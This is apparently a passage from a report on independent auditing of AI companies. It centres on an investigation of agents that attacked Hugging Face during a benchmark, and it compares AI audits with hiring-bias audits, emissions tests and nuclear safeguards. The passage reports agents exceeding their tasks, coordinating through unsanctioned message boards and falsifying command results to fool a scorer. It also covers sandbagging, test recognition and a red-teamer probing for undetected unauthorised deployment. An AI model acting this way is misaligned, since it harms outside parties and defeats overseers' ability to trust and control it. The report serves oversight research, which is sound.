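Greenblatt and Roger also warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations. Rewarding the model for successful attempts often worked instead, but the auditor then needs a reliable way to score the attempts.

An auditor and a developer could agree on a tampering test in advance. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures how readily the altered model complies with harmful requests and how capable it remains. Without the capability measure, a model that no longer refuses anything but can't answer competently would look more dangerous than it is.

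## Audits inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Leading AI companies usually decide how much access their auditors get, unlike in auditing experiments, where the researchers decide. Some published accounts of audits of these companies record what the auditors could examine, how their findings changed when they saw more, and which leads they could not pursue.

### Terms for outside testers in 2025

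OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways outsiders examined the company's models. Independent laboratories ran tests they had designed themselves. Subject experts tried a model on realistic tasks from their field and filled in surveys about how much it helped. In a methodology review, outsiders checked OpenAI's tests instead of running their own.

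OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders had the equipment or expertise to repeat the work. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of these and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers can find faults in a company's test this way, but they see only the behaviour that the test brought out.

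The testing laboratories could explore OpenAI's models more freely than they could report their findings. OpenAI gave them early versions of its models and let several of them read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI says this access helped them identify sandbagging they might otherwise have missed. But according to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers needed its written approval before publishing anything about their work. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract, so the public might never learn if a contract barred a tester from examining part of a model. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers, though some declined, and says that payment never depended on the results.

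### Seven questions about the Hugging Face attack

Much more is public about an audit that OpenAI hosted in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking benchmark. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which in summary were:

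1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and if so, how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for investigating such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

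OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. In an earlier conference talk, OpenAI had said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists both among the events the investigators did not examine.

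Within these limits, the investigators had considerable freedom. They could read the agents' raw reasoning, design their own searches, ask for more data and interview staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't use the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test an explanation by changing the model's circumstances and running it again.

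The investigators found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through a shared message board joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which led them to look for ways to cheat. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

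### How the evidence grew

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and METR's timeline of the three visits shows what they would have missed if they had stopped earlier.

| Visit | Main data | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and 1.2 million message-board entries late on the last day | No confident conclusions, because the investigators didn't know how complete the data were |
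| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, with more information about how OpenAI had chosen them | A clearer account of the agents' reasoning and kinds of message, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

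OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A search like this finds agents that obviously took part in the attack but can miss those that helped in other ways. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set. They offered to work with what they had if OpenAI preferred to move faster, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying the full request would take substantially longer.

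On their second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. With so few messages, the true traceable share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even 48% would mean that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then invited the investigators back to study a more complete set of transcripts.

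This time, OpenAI used a simple rule close to one that METR had proposed. It supplied every transcript of the two models' attempts at the benchmark between 7 and 13 July that named the main message board. The investigators repeated their test on a new random sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to a specific action and all but one of the others to a particular agent. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. One failure in a sample of 100 supports only a figure of about 95% or more, but that is still far higher than the earlier figure of a quarter.

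The extra work changed the answer to the fifth question, about concealment. An early scan for deception had missed agents altering the recorded results of their own commands. The investigators noticed some examples on the third visit, while following up that scan's results, and wrote a new scan to look for more. It found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the benchmark's scorer rather than people. An audit with the same seven questions would have missed this if it had ended on 6 August.

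On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a misunderstanding about how the agents worked together. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" on the message board and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name. One agent with that name had coordinated hundreds of others and, in Greenblatt's words, "orchestrated a significant fraction of this cheating research".

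These discoveries depended on the investigators' freedom to ask for more evidence, choose how to search it and follow up on what they found. Freedom to add new questions played no part, since the seven questions stayed the same throughout. We can't separate the effect of more transcripts from that of more time based on these visits. At each stage the investigators could only make requests, and OpenAI decided whether they would come back and what they would see.

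The investigators still ran out of time. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing for free and raised the maximum speed tenfold between the first visit and the third, to 400 million tokens a minute. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, with some serious errors: one analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators ran 12 scans over the full set but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them, including the scans for large joint projects and for attempts to evade security checks.

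GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR didn't notice it lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

### Leads that the agreement ruled out

The investigators had to abandon some promising leads because they fell outside the agreed scope. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they responded to requests from strangers on the message board. That was a question about training, so the investigators couldn't pursue it. Several researchers also said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This suggests a broader pattern, which the agreement also excluded from the investigation.

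Both leads came from conversations, and neither answers a question on the agreed list. An audit strictly limited to that list would probably not have recorded them. METR could at least publish them so that someone with a wider scope can investigate them.

METR had no transcripts from after 13 July, which made even an answer within the scope less certain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. According to its conference talk, by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the system hosting the board that they could probably have edited or deleted messages fairly easily. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but it couldn't check without the later transcripts.

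OpenAI and METR both published reports on the incident on 26 August, and OpenAI's drew partly on METR's findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and its scope did not include confirming that report or the conference talk. Readers therefore have two accounts of what the agents did during the attack, but only OpenAI's account of the events before and after it. They also have no independent assessment of whether OpenAI's repairs will work.

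The investigators also knew about the attack when they wrote their questions. Before July, an auditor might have asked whether a model would attack an outside company, but few would have thought to ask whether a thousand supposedly isolated agents had organised themselves through a message board. The success of these seven questions is therefore evidence that fixed questions can work well after a failure has come to light, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal one.

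### Redactions and METR's ties to OpenAI

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for an outline of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background about how it had trained and used the research model, and parts of the description of METR's methods.

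METR states at the top of the report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust this judgement because they can't see what is missing. For example, METR estimates that its transcripts lack 3% to 4% of the agents' activity because of technical resets, but OpenAI redacted part of the method behind this figure. Readers can follow METR's separate test with 100 random messages, which gives a consistent result. The statement about redactions also covers only the conclusions METR reached, not any evidence that the agreement kept out of the investigation from the start.

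Critics of voluntary audits can object that METR depends on the companies it examines. If it embarrasses OpenAI, OpenAI may not invite it back, and other companies may decide to investigate their incidents alone. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and says it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. It also revised the report's emphasis and tone in response to comments from OpenAI.

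METR replies that it stands by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment apart from the free computing, and it says that OpenAI answered questions openly, provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts and set a strong precedent. The report partly supports this reply, because METR published findings embarrassing to OpenAI and described the gaps in its evidence in detail. But dependence could matter more before an investigation begins, because an auditor who fears losing access may accept a narrow scope and then report honestly on everything inside it.

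### Pilots and reviews of risk reports

The Hugging Face investigation examined one incident in one company in detail. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

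Some of the work tested a company's defences, which no benchmark score for a model can measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorised deployment without getting caught.

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote itself. In such a review, the company chooses the claims and assembles most of the evidence, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports them. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examines the claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment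 training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Here the redactions made the company look better, and outsiders learned this only because a reviewer could read the full version and comment on the difference. A yes-or-no answer to "Is the risk low?" would have left out both this problem and METR's reason for agreeing. That reason matters because it will stop applying if the models become more capable.

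### Promises of employee-like access

An embedded evaluator is an outside auditor who works temporarily inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to host such evaluators. Anthropic pledged first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field.

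Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but METR's findings support the argument. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an ordinary pre-release audit would not have covered them. Embedded evaluators might also have missed the problem, since OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider and the attack still happened about two months after agents began using unsanctioned message boards in training.

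Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An evaluator who has only the model can't tell, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar case and suggests that working on a company's premises can give evaluators deeper access under tighter security. This would partly address the fear of leaks that leads companies to prefer fixed questions. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. At a minimum, the assessments should cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

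Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. The claims are fixed in advance, but the evaluators can choose and revise their methods. A broad claim, such as "our models have not tried to undermine our safeguards", covers many kinds of sabotage that nobody has listed. An audit of that claim would not cover other kinds of failure, such as sycophancy, unless the evaluators may also report what they come across. Apollo warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

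OpenAI published its own plans on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for security flaws, since publishing them could help attackers. But it also means the public may not hear of a failure until the company can say it has been fixed.

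### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms and notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord.

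| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | A training run, by analysing the model's internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
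| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, no results published on internal-only models |

METR's assessment leaves the most room for exploration. METR will study a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI chose, in which the model is rewarded for successful attempts. It may sample different versions of the model from that run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI explicitly wants METR to look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR could therefore find failures that no one named in advance, but only if they appear in this run.

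*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give Transluce's staff access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can also read raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and a selection of OpenAI's unpublished tests. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part.

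OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could seriously limit what the public learns. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the committee but not publish the result.

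Under unusual rules in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an employee says only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may publish the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Apollo can therefore use conversations with staff to decide what to investigate, but what it can publish may depend on a statement from OpenAI. OpenAI once gave METR a similar yes/no attestation about OpenAI's internal results, but under Apollo's agreement the evaluator can choose the question after talking to staff.

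OpenAI also approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators because "they tell you what you're missing."

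Her argument fits the Hugging Face investigation, in which staff supplied important leads that the agreed questions did not cover. An approved list makes such leads less likely, because OpenAI chooses who is on it and an employee with a concern about the company may hesitate to speak if OpenAI must hear about the conversation first. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

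The evaluators don't claim to have the access that Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire may well find problems that OpenAI can fix, but finding them is not the same as independently checking OpenAI's claims.

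Disclosure has improved in one respect since 2025. The contract excerpts from that year treated the terms of an agreement as confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo soon had reason to use this right, which it calls "meta-transparency".

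### Apollo's complaint about its scope

Apollo's assignment is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their own safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and versions from different points in training, relevant data and test results, monitoring records, and researchers who could give context.

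In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had, in his view, tried to influence a decision while talks continued.

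The two statements only partly conflict. Chen spoke of initial access, so OpenAI may intend to provide more later, while Meinke objected to how OpenAI understood the whole assignment. The announcement doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it promised "selected" models and "relevant" data, and OpenAI can argue that a small selection meets that description.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could test the first claim for only part of one model's training. It could not assess the third claim, because that requires records of how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" in a memo. METR's assignment also covers just one training run, but its stated task is to study that run, so the evidence matches the question.

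EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo still accepted them, so OpenAI benefited from a respected evaluator's name before the two sides had agreed on what the evaluator would see. But Apollo could make the dispute public while the scope could still change, rather than months later among a report's limitations. The talks were continuing as of 5 December 2026.

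## Fixed tests in hiring law, vehicle emissions and nuclear safeguards

Nobody will know for some time what OpenAI's evaluators have missed, but three other inspection systems have run long enough for outsiders to find problems that the official checks missed. They cover hiring software in New York City, diesel car exhaust, and nuclear material.

### The impact ratio in New York City

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex and race, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

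The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination.

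Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. For example, if a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores, the auditor still counts how many men and how many women score above the median for all 200.

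| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Get an interview | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The auditor only has to report the first row, which looks perfect, even though a man is nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview. She could work this out from the same scores if she knew the employer's cut-off.

The rule also allows auditors to pool data from several employers. If one employer's tool passes 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's passes 20 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the pooled ratio is 1.00, although each employer's ratio is 0.40. The required ratios don't cover age or disability, and they don't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

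Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. In the city's sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that table and comply with the law, though it might still be sued under other laws.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. Some audits used invented applicants, in at least one case with scores from a random-number generator. And 83% lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratios a good deal. For example, suppose a tool passes half the men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and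 found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may do more than the required calculations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. But nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required groups. Employers have little reason to pay for further questions, because a bad answer could help someone sue them.

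### Employers that posted no audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this applies, and two that use the same tool can decide differently. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

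In the audits that employers published in 2023, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. (The 53% from Gerchick and colleagues is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios.) Selective publication may partly explain why so few ratios were low. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

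In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

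The city took its 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only companies that had already posted something. The department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which would give it freer access. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so an employer that posts nothing may still escape notice.

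That could change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities.

Better statistics could have shown most of the failures in this case. A better fixed test would report the ratio at each employer's real cut-off and show how much the missing data could change it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend both, along with greater access for auditors. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a different approach in two states. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, regardless of audit results. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider evidence that an employer tested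 for bias. Employers in both states therefore have some reason to look for discrimination that New York's ratios don't cover.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

In the United States, regulators approved new cars with a published laboratory test, in which a car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers while instruments measure its exhaust. By 2012, tests in Europe had shown that diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful pollutant, on the road than in the laboratory. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, decided to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It gave the work to West Virginia University, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

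For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California: a highway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also put two of the cars through the official laboratory test. Those two were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

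| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | Not tested | Within the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

The first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had checked all the cars for faults and found none. A cold engine couldn't explain the gap, because they started the road tests with warm engines.

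These results didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The third car also went far over the limit in the mountains. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres but stayed below it when cruising on flat roads. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

Regulators then investigated the gap. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but when the California Air Resources Board tested repaired cars the next spring, their emissions were still too high. The board then devised a laboratory test that repeated one part of the official cycle over and over. In a September 2015 letter, it told Volkswagen that NOx emissions had kept rising as the test went on. Volkswagen's engineers admitted on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained a "defeat device". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained that the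 software detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time, and then switched on the full emission controls.

This was a masked failure, much like a language model behaving better when it recognises a benchmark. The official test measured the right pollutant accurately, but in conditions that the manufacturer could predict. The California board could show that something was wrong without access to the software, because it was free to choose a new test after seeing an odd result.

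The European Union's main remedy was a better fixed test, using road tests that a European Commission working group was already adding to the approval process before the scandal (ICCT, 2014). Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, on town, country and motorway roads. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Traffic and weather make each drive different, so a manufacturer can't program a car for one exact pattern of speeds. But the rules still limit the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles allowed in the test, and a car that is clean within those limits could still be dirty outside them.

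In September 2015, the US EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car in other conditions that drivers normally meet, without saying which ones. This gave its testers more freedom and made it harder for manufacturers to prepare.

### Iraq and the 1997 Additional Protocol

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors count and measure the material and compare the results with the country's records. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a country declares three containers that each hold four kilograms of uranium. An inspector who finds all 12 kilograms has shown that the declaration is correct. If the country also has a fourth container in an undeclared building, the declaration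 is incomplete, and weighing the other three more carefully won't reveal the fourth.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in a secret programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear site the inspectors visited, in buildings that their routine inspections did not cover. The IAEA had the power to request special inspections elsewhere, but had never used it to look for undeclared work.

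After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. Acting on intelligence, some of it from a defector, they found trucks carrying parts of large machines for enriching uranium. They photographed the trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Iraq's secret weapons programme was closer to a masked failure than an unnamed one, since the inspections were meant to prevent such a programme. But Iraq didn't have to recognise a test, because it already knew from the inspection rules where inspectors would and wouldn't go. New York's check of 32 published audits had a similar gap, because it could show errors in those audits but not which employers should have posted one.

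Checks of declared material can show that a declaration is incomplete. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But when the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the inspectors could not investigate the discrepancy further.

In 1997, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. It extends the fixed list of what countries must declare to include uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. It also gives inspectors more freedom to visit places to check for undeclared material or resolve an inconsistency. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as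 little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The host country may cover up sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

The remedy was the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare more and gives inspectors freer access. Before the IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, the country must have the protocol in force and the agency must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Otherwise, the agency usually limits its conclusion to the declared material. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

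In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker draws on this history to suggest starting AI verification with an incomplete system that already has the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The IAEA took six years after the war to approve the new protocol, which countries then had to adopt one by one, and AI could change a great deal during a similar delay.

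### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The hiring tools covered by New York's law are AI, but they are much easier to audit than a chatbot. Each tool sorts applicants for a job, so an auditor can count the results. A chatbot is built on a general-purpose model that does thousands of different tasks, and no single ratio covers them all.

NOx is also easy to measure. The same kind of instrument works in a laboratory and on a mountain road, and everyone agrees on the unit. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of a road test would be a sample of its real conversations, but someone would have to judge whether each answer was deceptive or harmful.

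Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, so they could eventually explain it. A language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. The developer's staff may not know this has happened, so an auditor can't rely on them to disclose it.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on counting. If a country secretly moves uranium out of a declared store, the store contains less uranium. A company can copy a model's weights and leave the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds every declared copy still can't rule out others. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide, and Baker focuses on this kind of AI development. But a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, so counting chips would work better for checking limits on large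 training runs than for finding secret copies.

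## Designs and rules that combine exploration with fixed questions

Regulators devised new tests to investigate the gap in the American emissions test only after university researchers exposed it. An AI audit could include both steps from the start, with an auditor exploring the system and turning what she learns into a fixed check that keeps running after she leaves. Another way to combine exploration with fixed questions is to let an AI auditor explore private data inside a sealed machine that releases only an agreed kind of answer.

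### Exploring first, then fixing a check

The explore-then-fix cycle works like this:

1. An independent auditor works inside the company for a while, with access to its data and part of its code. She learns how its systems fit together and decides which questions are worth asking.
2. She turns a question into a program that runs in an enclave on the company's own records, perhaps once a week, and releases a short answer such as yes or no.
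3. She comes back from time to time to confirm that the program still receives data from the systems the company really uses, and to look for new questions.

The company has to give wide access only during the visits, and the weekly answers reveal very little in between. With weekly checks, the auditor learns much sooner about failures she has already named. If she visits every six months, a problem that starts at a random time will last three months on average before her next visit. A weekly check that covers the problem could catch it within days.

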